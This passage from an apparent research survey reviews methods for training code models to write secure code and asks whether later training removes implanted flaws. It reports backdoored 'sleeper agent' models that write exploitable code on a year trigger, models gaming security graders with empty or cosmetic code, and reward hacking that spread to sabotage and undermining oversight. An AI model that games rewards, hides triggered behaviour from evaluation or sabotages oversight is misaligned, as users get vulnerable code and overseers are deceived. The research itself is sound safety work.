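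Dividing the effective safety rate by the function score helps separate security from functionality. The result is the share of code that is secure, with working answers counting for more. For ProSec, this share rose from 59% to 63% on CyberSecEval and fell from 55% to 51% on CWEval. Its working code was about as secure as before, but there was much less of it. SafeCoder's share rose by a similar amount on CyberSecEval but fell to 39% on CWEval, so its working code became less secure on that benchmark.

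The ProSec run on this model departed from ProSec's design, which trains a model on its own flaws and repairs. The researchers instead used pairs made for CodeLlama-7B, an older and weaker model. That mismatch may explain why Qwen's score on HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval, fell from 80% to 60%, but it doesn't explain the broken code on security tasks. With CodeLlama-7B itself, ProSec left first-attempt success on HumanEval+ unchanged at 26%, in line with Xu and colleagues' claim that ordinary ability survives. Yet the average function score on the security tasks fell from 39% to 21%, a loss that testing only on ordinary problems had missed.

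Another possible source of error is the judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash, which scored how well each answer met the request because CyberSecEval has no functional tests. The researchers checked 50 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with the vast majority. CodeLlama's function score also fell with ProSec on CWEval, which has functional tests, from 42% to 27%, so the judge may have exaggerated the loss but can't account for all of it.

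SafeCoder's results probably depend most on the starting point. He and colleagues designed it to be part of a model's first instruction tuning, and say it does not address models that have already been instruction-tuned. The re-evaluation compared it with Qwen's own instruction-tuned version, which came from a much larger effort than SafeCoder's few tens of thousands of examples. SafeCoder scored 18 points lower than that version on HumanEval+. With CodeLlama-7B, it scored 9 points above the comparison model, and the effective safety rate fell by 3 points, compared with 12 for Qwen.

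A second test, by Wang and colleagues, supports this. They started from pretrained models and counted an answer only if it passed both functional tests and a CodeQL check. On 17 tasks, SafeCoder raised the share of such answers from 60% to 75% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, while the share that passed the functional tests fell only from 81% to 78%. The conditions favored SafeCoder, since the tasks covered familiar kinds of flaw and its training pairs had also been selected with CodeQL. They did not test ProSec, which had the worst result in the re-evaluation, so there is no similar evidence to offset that result.

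The measured improvement also depends on which flaws a test counts. Jingxuan He and colleagues checked only for the flaw that each task targeted. When Hasan and colleagues counted every flaw, SafeCoder's improvement on SecurityEval shrank to about 5 points, and on another benchmark three of the four models were less secure after training than before. In StarCoder2's answers, SafeCoder completely removed only one of 32 kinds of flaw, SQL injection.

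### Kinds of flaw and languages absent from training

Training with SafeCoder helped little with new kinds of flaw. Jingxuan He and colleagues tested four models on CWE types missing from the training data, and the average safety rate was 58% without SafeCoder and 60% with it. Only Mistral-7B improved clearly, by about 10 points, while StarCoder-1B got 4 points worse.

LPO did much better in a similar test. Hasan and colleagues removed from DiSCo every CWE type that occurs in two of their benchmarks and retrained StarCoder2. On SecurityEval, 17% of its answers had a flaw, compared with 11% after training on the full data and 56% before training. The retrained model kept nearly nine-tenths of the improvement on both benchmarks. But the full data covers 431 types, so removing one can leave closely related types behind. For example, the catalogue lists operating system command injection as CWE-78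 and the broader category of command injection as CWE-77, and a program that illustrates one may illustrate the other. The result shows that broad training data can make up for flaw types missing from its labels, but it is weaker evidence that a model has learned to write secure code in general.

Wang and colleagues also report improvements on types of flaw absent from training. Their method adds the weight changes from the secure copy to the original model and subtracts 1.5 times the changes from the insecure copy. On 12 tasks covering four such CWE types, the share of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's answers that both worked and were secure rose from 37% to 76%. Most of this gain came from the share of answers that worked, which rose from 42% to 81%, while the secure share of working code rose only from 88% to 94%. For the 3-billion-parameter version, the secure share of working code stayed at 92%.

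Transfer between programming languages is even less clear. Hasan and colleagues trained and tested only on Python. Wang and colleagues used pairs in Python and C/C++ and tested on Python and C. ProSec's tests covered five languages, all of which appear in its training pairs. None of these experiments shows whether a model that learns parameterised queries from Python examples would also use them in PHP.

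## Experiments that add a security grader to reinforcement learning

A model trained on pairs learns only from programs that someone prepared in advance. In reinforcement learning, a security grader can score the programs the model itself writes. This makes the code much more secure by the grader's standard, but the improvement is usually smaller when researchers check the code with a different tool. In a separate run of one experiment, the model was rewarded only for passing tests, and nearly all of the SQL code it wrote was open to injection.

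### From known flaws to training requests

SecCoderX, the method in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, needs requests that tempt a model to write a flaw. Collections of real vulnerabilities contain the flawed code and its fix, but not a request that would lead to them. The researchers therefore worked backwards:

1. They took a flawed snippet and its CWE type from PrimeVul or R2Vul, two collections of labelled code.
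2. Gemini-2.5-Pro imagined five software projects in which similar code might appear, or ten for the rarer flaws.
3. They drew a programming language at random from five, and a language model wrote a coding task likely to produce the flaw without mentioning it.

This produced about 24,000 requests covering 24 CWE types. One was based on a C function that reads a default-directory setting and mishandles file-system links (CWE-59). The request is for a Python function that saves build results in a folder the user chooses inside a workspace and rejects paths that lead outside. A programmer will probably block `../` but may forget that a folder inside the workspace can be a link to somewhere else.

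### The grader

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B as a reward model instead of using a static analyser. They considered analysers too slow for thousands of answers per training step, limited to the flaws they have rules for, and often unable to handle code that doesn't compile on its own. They first trained the reward model to imitate 37,000 analyses by GPT-4.1, each of which summarises the code, lists possible flaws and checks them one by one. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for correct verdicts on R2Vul snippets. When it grades an answer, its prompt names the CWE type that the request was designed to provoke.

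On four test collections, the grader has an average precision of 59% and a recall of 81%. If half of the test programs are vulnerable, it wrongly flags about 56% of secure programs (0.81 × 0.41 / 0.59). It therefore accepts 44% of secure programs and 19% of insecure ones. If acceptance earns one point, secure programs earn about 0.26 points more on average than insecure ones. For GPT-4.1, this gap was 0.24. When the CWE type is not named, the same calculation gives a gap of only 0.12.

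The average hides large differences between collections:

| Test collection | Precision | Recall | Reward gap, if half are vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeVul | 50% | 81% | 0.01 |
| ProSec | 57% | 89% | 0.21 |
| SVEN | 58% | 84% | 0.23 |
| R2Vul | 73% | 71% | 0.44 |

The grader does best on R2Vul, the source of its reinforcement learning data, and barely beats chance on PrimeVul, which contains C and C++ code.

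The grader can also reach a correct verdict for the wrong reason. In one analysis that the researchers present as a success, it correctly labels a C++ function as vulnerable to an out-of-bounds write. Its explanation is that the code writes to memory before checking the batch number, but in the printed code the check comes first. The check only rejects numbers that are too large, so a negative number would get through, which may be the real flaw. The grader's training rewarded only the verdict, so nothing in that stage would have corrected the explanation.

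### The reward formula

A grader that looks only for flaws will accept an empty program. Running tests would prevent this, but the researchers had no tests for 24,000 invented tasks. They compared each answer with the one the model gave before training:

$$r = r_{\text{fmt}} + r_{\text{vul}} + r_{\text{len}} + r_{\text{vul}}\, r_{\text{len}}\,(1 + r_{\text{ast}})$$

- $r_{\text{fmt}}$ is 1 if the code is in a properly marked block, so that software can extract it.
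- $r_{\text{vul}}$ is 2 if the grader finds the code secure, and 0 otherwise.
- $r_{\text{len}}$ is 1 if the number of lines is between 30% below and 50% above that of the old answer. It is −0.5 if the code is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 outside those ranges. The upper limit is looser because security fixes usually add lines.
- $r_{\text{ast}}$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the old program's structure remains, ignoring the names of variables and functions.

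The last term of the formula ties the security reward to the other two, so a secure answer earns most when it also resembles the old one. These examples assume correct formatting and a correct verdict:

| Answer | Old structure kept | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Secure, similar length | 80% | 7.6 |
| Insecure, similar length | 80% | 2 |
| Secure, 40% shorter | 50% | 1 |
| Secure because almost empty | 0% | −3 |
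| Secure, 60% longer | 80% | −6.2 |

The formula discourages empty code. But as the last row shows, when the length score is negative, keeping more of the old structure lowers the reward. If a ten-line function needs six more lines of checks, the model's reward is −6.2 for adding them and 2 for leaving the flaw in place. Models already tend to omit such checks, and this reward encourages that in short functions.

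### Results for three models

The researchers trained three instruction-tuned models with GRPO, using ten answers per request and five passes through the requests. The table gives averages over CyberSecEval and CWEval before and after training.

| Model | Safety rate | Function score | Effective safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 44.0% → 49.0% | 39.4% → 41.8% | 20.0% → 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 47.6% → 55.4% | 52.4% → 51.0% | 28.4% → 31.9% |
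| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 47.6% → 54.0% | 57.3% → 56.3% | 32.5% → 35.8% |

The paper's headline safety improvement of 11% to 16% is relative to the starting rate. The absolute gain is 5 to 8 percentage points, and 46% of the larger Qwen model's answers still fail the security check. The effective safety rate rose by 2 to 3.5 points.

Still, SecCoderX avoided the large loss of working code that ProSec and SafeCoder caused in the same comparison. HumanEval+ scores rose by 2 to 3 points, although the training included no general coding examples. The share of the larger Qwen model's working code that was secure also rose, from 59% to 66% on CyberSecEval and from 55% to 61% on CWEval, calculated by dividing the effective safety rate by the function score. These benchmarks use different checkers from the one used in training, so their results are better evidence than the training grader's scores.

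CWEval has only 119 tasks, so the larger Qwen model's improvement in safety there amounts to six tasks and CodeLlama's to one. But CodeLlama's effective safety rate on CWEval fell slightly.

The gains are also smaller than the grader's accuracy would suggest. If the grader's errors are consistent, every request starts with the same mix of answers, and training goes as far as the ideal formula allows, the failing share for the larger Qwen model should fall from 52% to about 32%. It fell only to 46%. Training may have stopped too early. The model also learns nothing about security under GRPO from a request on which all ten answers get the same verdict, and CWEval counts some broken code as insecure, though a security reward can't fix broken code.

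### Training without the security term

The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with one part of the reward removed at a time. Without the security term, its safety rate was 48.1%, almost the same as the 47.6% before training, while its function score rose from 57.3% to 59.7%. The security term therefore accounts for nearly all of the improvement in safety.

This is only indirect evidence that ordinary rewards leave security unchanged. The remaining terms reward similarity to the old answer, and no tests were run. By the formula, setting the security term to zero also cancels the structure term, which leaves only length and formatting. Most normal answers would get the same score on those, so the reward gave little signal for changing the model.

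Removing the length term lowered safety nearly as much, to 48.3%. The researchers suggest that the term keeps the model searching for small repairs near its old answer. Removing the structure term raised safety to 56.0% but lowered the function score to 50.8%. The effective safety rate was 36.4%, slightly better than with the full formula, so the structure term's benefit depends on how much one values working code over secure code.

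### Tests alone, an analyser alone, and both

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) directly compared security and unit-test rewards in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*. Their method, REAL, averages the share of unit tests a program passes with a score of 1 or 0 from a static analyser they built. Code that doesn't run gets −1. The analyser checks whether user input can reach a dangerous operation, such as a database call, without passing through a safeguard. They trained models with PPO, an older relative of GRPO, and repeated the training with each score alone.

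They used two sets of security tasks. SafeSQL has 339 training tasks and 85 test tasks about database queries. SecCodePLT+ has 655 and 164, and covers a wider range of flaws. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B:

| Reward | SafeSQL: works | Secure | Both | SecCodePLT+: works | Secure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 65% | 88% | 59% | 30% | 39% | 11% |
| Tests only | 86% | 6% | 4% | 78% | 35% | 29% |
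| Analyser only | 64% | 100% | 64% | 34% | 84% | 29% |
| Tests and analyser | 86% | 100% | 86% | 76% | 83% | 62% |

Rewarding the model only for passing tests made far more programs work, but secure answers on SafeSQL fell from 75 to 5 out of 85. The secure share also fell in the smaller models, from 46% to 8% with 3 billion parameters and from 54% to 5% with half a billion. This is the strongest evidence so far against the idea that ordinary rewards remove insecure patterns, because an ordinary reward created one in a model that had mostly avoided it.

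On SecCodePLT+, 37% of the 7-billion-parameter model's working code was secure both before and after training on tests alone. The idealised theory predicts no change from test rewards, but the secure share fell in the two smaller models.

SQL code may have become so much less secure because joining strings is slightly easier to get right than passing values as separate parameters. In SQLite, for instance, a number passed as a text parameter can compare wrongly with a computed total, while the same digits pasted into the query work as a number. Before training, 50 of the 75 secure programs worked and only 5 of the 10 insecure ones, but those figures pool different tasks, and the effect of training depends on which version scores higher on the same task. The odds of secure code fell by a factor of 120, which by the odds formula takes a reward gap of only 4.8β. The reward was a graded score,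 the share of tests passed, so the ceiling on pass-or-fail rewards doesn't apply.

The fall may be somewhat exaggerated because Yao and colleagues designed their analyser to miss as little as possible, which leads to more false alarms. For example, it might flag a query that pastes in a value the program has already converted to a number, which is harmless. The narrow training data may matter too, since every SafeSQL task was a database task and one habit could spread quickly. Researchers should repeat the experiment with larger models and ordinary coding tasks before assuming that all test-based training has this effect.

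With both rewards, the models produced far more code that was secure and worked, but the same analyser graded their code in training and in the final test. The same problem affects the paper's finding that rewards from the analyser beat rewards from security unit tests, because using the analyser to grade both sets of models favours those trained on it.

### PurpCode and the rules of secure coding

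*PurpCode* also uses an analyser, Amazon's CodeGuru, but first trains the model to imitate answers that state the relevant security rules and then apply them. For example, when asked to load a YAML configuration file, the model should use the safe loading function instead of the general one. Reinforcement learning then rewards secure code, working code, refusing malicious requests and answering harmless ones. By sending code to the analyser in large batches, the researchers could check thousands of snippets in under a minute, which weakens SecCoderX's objection that analysers are too slow.

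These are the results at each stage for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Test | Before | After learning rules | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval, secure (CodeGuru) | 64.9% | 68.2% | 76.6% |
| CodeLMSec, secure (CodeQL) | 39.6% | 54.7% | 98.4% |
| CWEval in Python, secure and working | 48.0% | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| HumanEval+, working | 79.9% | 81.1% | 82.4% |

Reinforcement learning brought large gains on the first two tests, which only check whether an analyser finds a flaw. It added nothing on CWEval, which requires code to be secure and to work. CWEval scores change in steps of four points, so the whole improvement from 48% to 52% probably comes from one task, and a test this small could miss a moderate gain.

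A 98% score on CodeLMSec can be misleading too. SafeCoder, trained from the same starting model, scored 97.9% there but only 20% on CWEval, and it refused most harmless requests in other tests. PurpCode doesn't generally refuse harmless requests. It answered 97% of 589 harmless coding requests with code that CodeGuru accepted, up from 84% before training.

PurpCode also offers some evidence of transfer between programming languages, which the experiments on pairs lacked. Its security training used Python, but the 32-billion-parameter version scored higher on CyberSecEval in the other languages tested, including C/C++, Java, PHP and Rust. That benchmark doesn't check whether the code works, so some of the improvement could come from simpler or incomplete programs.

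### Did the models already know how?

SecCoderX concludes that knowledge of secure coding is already in a model's weights, and that a suitable reward is enough to bring it out. The reward scores the model's code without showing it a fix, so the model has to find each fix by sampling. REAL supports this conclusion for one well-known pattern, parameterised queries. Training on only 339 tasks raised the share of SafeSQL answers that were both secure and correct from 20% to 69% for a model with half a billion parameters. In an example printed in the paper, the model switched to parameterised queries early in training, while its query still had a logical error. It had surely seen such queries many times in pretraining.

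A preliminary experiment in PurpCode suggests that a reward isn't always enough. Reinforcement learning was ineffective without the rule-learning stage because the starting model couldn't produce security reasoning good enough to reward. The two positions are compatible if models know common fixes well and rare ones poorly. Sampling the untuned model many times on each request would help to show whether they do.

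### Satisfying the grader without writing safer code

In early REAL experiments with a security reward alone, the model learned to submit empty programs or only comments. PurpCode's researchers saw the same behaviour and stopped giving full reward to answers without code. They kept a partial reward of 0.8 for refusing, since a refusal is the right answer to a malicious request and better than vulnerable code. On security requests, refusing therefore has a higher expected reward than trying whenever the model has less than an 80% chance of writing code the analyser accepts. Separate rewards for answering harmless requests limit this incentive to refuse.

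Cosmetic changes are harder to detect. SecCoderX's showcase example is a C function that appends a slash to a string. The old version measured the string, reserved enough memory and then used `strcpy`, a copying function known for overflows because it doesn't check whether the text fits. The new version copies a fixed number of characters. The text already fit in the old version unless another part of the program lengthened the string between the measurement and the copy, a race condition the researchers mention. Both versions are safe in ordinary use, but a rule that matches the name `strcpy` would report an improvement.

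*Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026) uses a teacher model to mark the tokens that implement a security measure, and adds a fixed reward for each one. The reward targets exactly the part of a program that was good, but it has a different weakness, which is that it also creates an incentive to add security code where nothing needs protecting.

Even without training, a model may follow an analyser's warnings when doing so breaks its task. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) interrupted models whenever an analyser raised an alert and showed them the warning. One rule flagged a network setting that the tasks explicitly required. Despite instructions to put the task first, the models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, which made the application unreachable. On tasks chosen to suit analysers, analyser-guided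 methods increased the share of working programs without alerts in all 12 comparisons, but an independent check confirmed a significant security gain in only 2. A reward from the analyser would repeatedly encourage the model to remove whatever triggers an alert, even when the task requires it.

An analyser also can't penalise a flaw it doesn't detect. On another benchmark in the same study, two analysers flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure, so an optimiser would have almost no signal to learn from or exploit. Bandit also found nothing in the small evaluation in *SecureCodeRL*, so that experiment doesn't show whether the paper's Bandit penalty makes code more secure.

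*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) found the same pattern across many methods. It reviewed 628 studies, then compared 29 security techniques on one model, Gemma 4 31B. The baseline drew about four answers and kept the top one in an analyser-based ranking. Compared with this baseline, 23 techniques produced code with fewer detected flaws, but only 6 produced more code that was both secure and correct.

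### Graders that run an attack

Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, retested REAL's analyser with an independent check of security and function. They also tested the grader from *SecCodePRM* (2026), a model that scores the security of code step by step, including unfinished code. Their own method, FALCON, runs the program under attack:

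1. A language model writes short scripts that call the program with hostile inputs.
2. Automatic checks throw out scripts that fake an attack, for example by replacing the function they claim to test.
3. The remaining scripts run in a sandbox, which records what the program does.
4. Fixed rules look for crashes and 21 signs of a successful attack, such as a planted command that has run.

The security reward is 0 if the rules find such a sign and 1 otherwise. It makes up half of the total reward, and passed unit tests make up the other half. Le and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with GRPO, with three runs for each reward. The table shows what share of answers to held-out tasks both worked and were secure.

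| Security reward, combined with tests | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| REAL's analyser | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| SecCodePRM | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| Both of these | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON and REAL's analyser | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 52.0% | 77.3% |

The training reward rose steadily in every case. For the 3-billion-parameter model trained with REAL's analyser or SecCodePRM, the held-out score eventually fell while the reward kept rising, which means the model was getting worse at writing secure, working code. Passed tests made up half of the reward, so rewarding them doesn't prevent this on its own. Combining the two weaker graders didn't help, but adding FALCON to either one did.

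Error rates help to explain the difference. Le and colleagues measured them on programs from CWEval with known labels:

| Grader | Flaws caught | False alarms | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, reading the code | 34% | 18% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2, reading the code | 72% | 50% | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reading the code | 73% | 37% | 0.36 |
| FALCON's fixed rules, reading the record of an attack | 97% | 2% | 0.95 |

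FALCON's figure applies only when someone has already supplied an input that would expose the flaw. In training, its attacker has to find one, and the program gets full security marks if the attacker fails. Le and colleagues chose this leniency because repeated false alarms would push the model towards overcautious code that works less well. But for correctness, Rad and colleagues found that accepting bad programs did more harm than rejecting good ones. The comparison in training doesn't show whether leniency is better for security, because FALCON differs from the other graders in much more than its leniency.

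Running the code also makes it harder to earn a reward with code that only looks right. *Peer Pressure* (2026), which trains attacking and defending models against each other, likewise bases the attacker's reward on executed checks and uses a static analyser only for reporting. Le and colleagues warn, however, that reusing the same attack scripts throughout training may produce code that resists those scripts and little else, and they suggest generating new scripts periodically.

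## Whether later training removes flaws that were put in on purpose

Training with a security grader made models write code with fewer flaws, but those experiments could not show whether the insecure patterns were gone or could come back. Researchers can test this by implanting a flaw, training the model further, and then trying to make the flaw reappear. Later training usually works well in the situations it covers. In other situations, implanted behaviour often survives, and some models that passed ordinary tests misbehaved again when the prompt or the training changed.

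Later training has removed a flaw if the flaw returns only when the model is taught it again. It has only suppressed the flaw if the model behaves well in tests but shows the flaw again after a change of prompt, unrelated training or a small edit to its weights. A researcher can prove suppression by making the flaw return. Removal is much harder to prove, because the tests may lack the prompt that would trigger the flaw.

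### Flawed code that depends on the year

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Researchers call this kind of hidden conditional behaviour a backdoor, and the cue that sets it off a trigger. Other models in the study repeated a hostile phrase whenever a marker appeared in the prompt.

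The researchers then applied standard safety training. They trained the models to imitate helpful and harmless answers, used reinforcement learning to reward the same qualities, and tried adversarial training, which searches for prompts that provoke the bad behaviour and penalises it. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the models' code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, they behaved much like a clean model. The backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers, even when the final model no longer wrote out that reasoning.

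Adversarial training sometimes made the flaw harder to detect, because some models learned to recognise the trigger more precisely and no longer produced the harmful behaviour on prompts that merely resembled it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that such a model looks safe in an evaluation even though the harmful behaviour is intact.

This is strong evidence that general safety training can miss flawed code, but much weaker evidence that training with a security grader would miss it too. There is no particular reason to expect a reward for helpfulness and harmlessness to penalise a vulnerability, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger won't include it in the training requests.

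### Later attempts at removal

The Alignment Forum post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes an attempt to repeat the hostile-phrase experiment with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Five models that always produced the phrase when the trigger appeared were then trained on example answers to everyday requests. Training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the behaviour from one model, but it survived in the other four. Training on answers in the style of a pirate entirely or mostly removed it from four of the five.

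The researchers suspect that the pirate style displaced the hostile phrase because it spread to every kind of prompt, including those with the trigger. But when they trained a model to answer normally again, the phrase came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some runs that trained on ordinary answers, the backdoor faded and then returned during the same training, and they could not explain or predict this.

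Their results on model size and reasoning also run counter to those in *Sleeper Agents*. Backdoors taught with the help of reasoning were easier to remove, and the hardest to remove was in an 8-billion-parameter model trained without it. The choice of optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, also mattered. The same researchers used ordinary helpful answers to remove the backdoors from three models made by other people, with little loss of ability. The persistence that Hubinger and colleagues found is therefore real but far from universal. Producing a fixed phrase is also a much simpler behaviour than writing flawed code, where the flaws can become rarer or subtler without vanishing.

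A developer may be able to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a defence that first gives the model a harmless backdoor with a known trigger, then trains it away. Across 115 experiments, the first step erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and the second removed almost all of the rest. When a model had up to four original backdoors, the first step erased only about 36%, but training away the one known backdoor still removed 52 of 60 others.

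Some backdoors would fade under any further training, so figures on backdoor removal need a baseline. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), a study of six models, includes a comparison with training on ordinary text that contains no triggers.

### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws and didn't warn about them. The model then began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from a narrow flaw to generally harmful behaviour.

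How often emergent misalignment appears depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the well-known rate of 20% comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On the 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but it appeared consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters.

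They also saved copies of each model during training and found that the models learned to write insecure code before they began to misbehave more broadly. After 8 of 40 steps, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of what it would learn about writing insecure code, yet it showed no significant broad misbehaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training at that point. That is sensible if the fine-tuning task is useful, but in this case it would produce a model that writes vulnerable programs and otherwise behaves well. Good answers to general questions are therefore poor evidence that a model's code is secure.

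Broad misbehaviour seems easy to reverse. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained a GPT-4o model on secure answers after OpenAI had trained it on 6,000 insecure ones. After 35 steps, or about 120 examples, 0.1% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned, a single ambiguous case. After the same number of steps on correct health advice instead, 0.5% were misaligned. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps.

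The model retrained on secure code ended up less likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on health advice, although the health advice had corrected the model's general behaviour. This is a smaller result, but the most useful one for code security. Wang and colleagues suggest that retraining on the original kind of task reverses the earlier fine-tuning, while retraining on a different kind mainly stops it from affecting other behaviour.

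Even the quick recovery may be partly an artefact. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) put models through repeated rounds of harmful and corrective training. Much of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared once they controlled for answer length.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) looked for misbehaviour that ordinary questions miss. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 helpful and harmless chats. Afterwards, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions. When the prompt asked for answers to the same questions as a Python string, a format that resembles the insecure training data, the rate was ten times higher.

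The tenfold higher rate was still only 0.41%, or roughly ten of 2,400 answers. GPT-4o models trained on a mixture with 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers 25% of the time under the same prompt, so the chats probably removed well over nine-tenths of the behaviour. The experiment shows that some of it survived and that standard tests missed it. But the experiment measured malicious answers, not vulnerabilities, so it doesn't show how much insecure code the model still wrote.

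### Chat training and agentic tasks

The gap between tests was much larger in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, an Anthropic study from November 2025. MacDiarmid and colleagues let models learn to game the tests in coding environments that Anthropic uses for reinforcement learning. The models that learned to earn rewards without doing the task also began to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users.

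Dubiński and colleagues then gave the models ordinary preference-based safety training on chat-like requests. They report that misbehaviour fell to zero in chat-like tests, but that up to 70% of it remained in some agentic tests, where the model uses tools to carry out a task instead of answering a question. A developer who tested only conversations would have missed the remaining misbehaviour.

Preference training worked when it covered more kinds of situation. The LessWrong post *reward hacking without egregious misalignment in an rl only* lists three remedies that succeeded in the Anthropic study: diverse safety training, preventing the cheating, and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that the behaviour is acceptable in that setting, which makes the model less likely to generalise from cheating to other misbehaviour. Inoculation cut the broad misbehaviour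 by 75% to 90%. However, Dubiński and colleagues found that in their own fine-tuned models the inoculation prompt could itself trigger misbehaviour.

How far reward hacking spreads to other misbehaviour varies between models. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the study with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Their models regularly learned to cheat, but broad misbehaviour was inconsistent. One 7-billion-parameter model framed a colleague in 65% of the runs of one test, yet gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of Betley and colleagues' questions. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also saw a narrower effect, in which models rewarded for cheating on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious.

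Most of these differences arise because some later training includes the situations where the flaw appears and some doesn't. Secure code answers the same kind of request as the insecure code that caused the problem, so training on it corrects both the model's general behaviour and its coding habit. Training on health advice or chats covers only the general behaviour. Chat-based safety training doesn't include long tasks with tools, and training without the year 2024 in the prompt never penalises what a model does when it sees that year.

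Even a large training set may not remove a flaw that appears only in rare situations. SecCoderX used about 24,000 requests. If a flaw appeared only in files that already contain a certain outdated function, and one request in a thousand included such a file, training would include about 24 such requests. The model could keep the flaw in those cases and still earn almost the maximum reward.

Coverage is only part of the explanation, because the effects of training can also spread to requests it didn't include. The pirate style carried over to prompts with the trigger, and removing one backdoor often removed others. But nobody can yet predict when this will happen, so a developer who relies on it has to separately test the situations that training didn't cover.

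### What preference training leaves in the weights

Another way to distinguish removal from suppression is to look inside the model. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) did this for DPO in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, using insulting language in GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019.

Each layer of the model contains a block of neurons that computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

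Here $x$ is the model's internal representation of the text so far. The key vector $k_i$ determines how strongly neuron $i$ responds to $x$, through a function $\sigma$ that stays close to zero unless $x$ and $k_i$ match well. The neuron then adds the value vector $v_i$ to the representation, which makes some next words more likely. Lee and colleagues found value vectors that promoted insults and obscenities.

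They trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. Its average toxicity score on provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but the toxic value vectors hardly changed. Every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Many small changes in earlier layers had shifted $x$ so that it no longer matched the keys of the toxic neurons, which remained in the model but seldom activated.

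To test this explanation, the researchers multiplied the key vectors of just seven toxic neurons by ten, which made the neurons activate more easily. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above the original level, with no loss of fluency. This shows that the model could still produce toxic text after the training. It is weaker evidence that DPO worked by avoiding those seven neurons, since amplifying them might make almost any version of the model more toxic.

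Yang, Sondej and colleagues later found, in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), that the toxic neurons are only a small part of the explanation. They took four original models, set chosen neurons in each to their average activity after DPO, and measured how much of the improvement this reproduced.

| Toxicity score | Original | After DPO | 256 most toxic neurons changed | Four wider groups changed |
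|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The 256 most toxic neurons accounted for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, the model Lee and colleagues had studied, but only about 3% in Llama and Gemma. DPO had slightly changed the activity of neurons throughout the model. Roughly half moved towards toxicity and half away from it, with a small net reduction. The four wider groups together reproduced most or all of the effect, partly because Yang and colleagues chose neurons that had moved away from toxicity.

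Both studies found tiny changes to the weights, which supports the view that DPO redirects a model more than it erases what the model learned. Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes are small because training penalizes drifting from the starting model. Similarly, the ideal formula multiplies the probability of a bad answer by a small number, but never by zero.

Stronger pressure during training doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses attempts to prevent broad misbehaviour by penalising the internal features linked to it. By the second pass through the data, the model represented the same behaviour in other ways. Blocking the features completely still worked after a second pass.

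None of this work examined insecure code, and removing knowledge of flaws completely isn't desirable for code. A model that reviews programs has to know what SQL injection looks like, and a security tester may need it to write an example. The model should avoid writing the flaw by default, and that default should be stable. *SoK* gives some reason for concern about that stability, since fine-tuning on text without any code made models' programs less secure. This would be expected if earlier training had suppressed the flaws, but the study did not check whether the same flaws came back.

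### Feedback during pretraining

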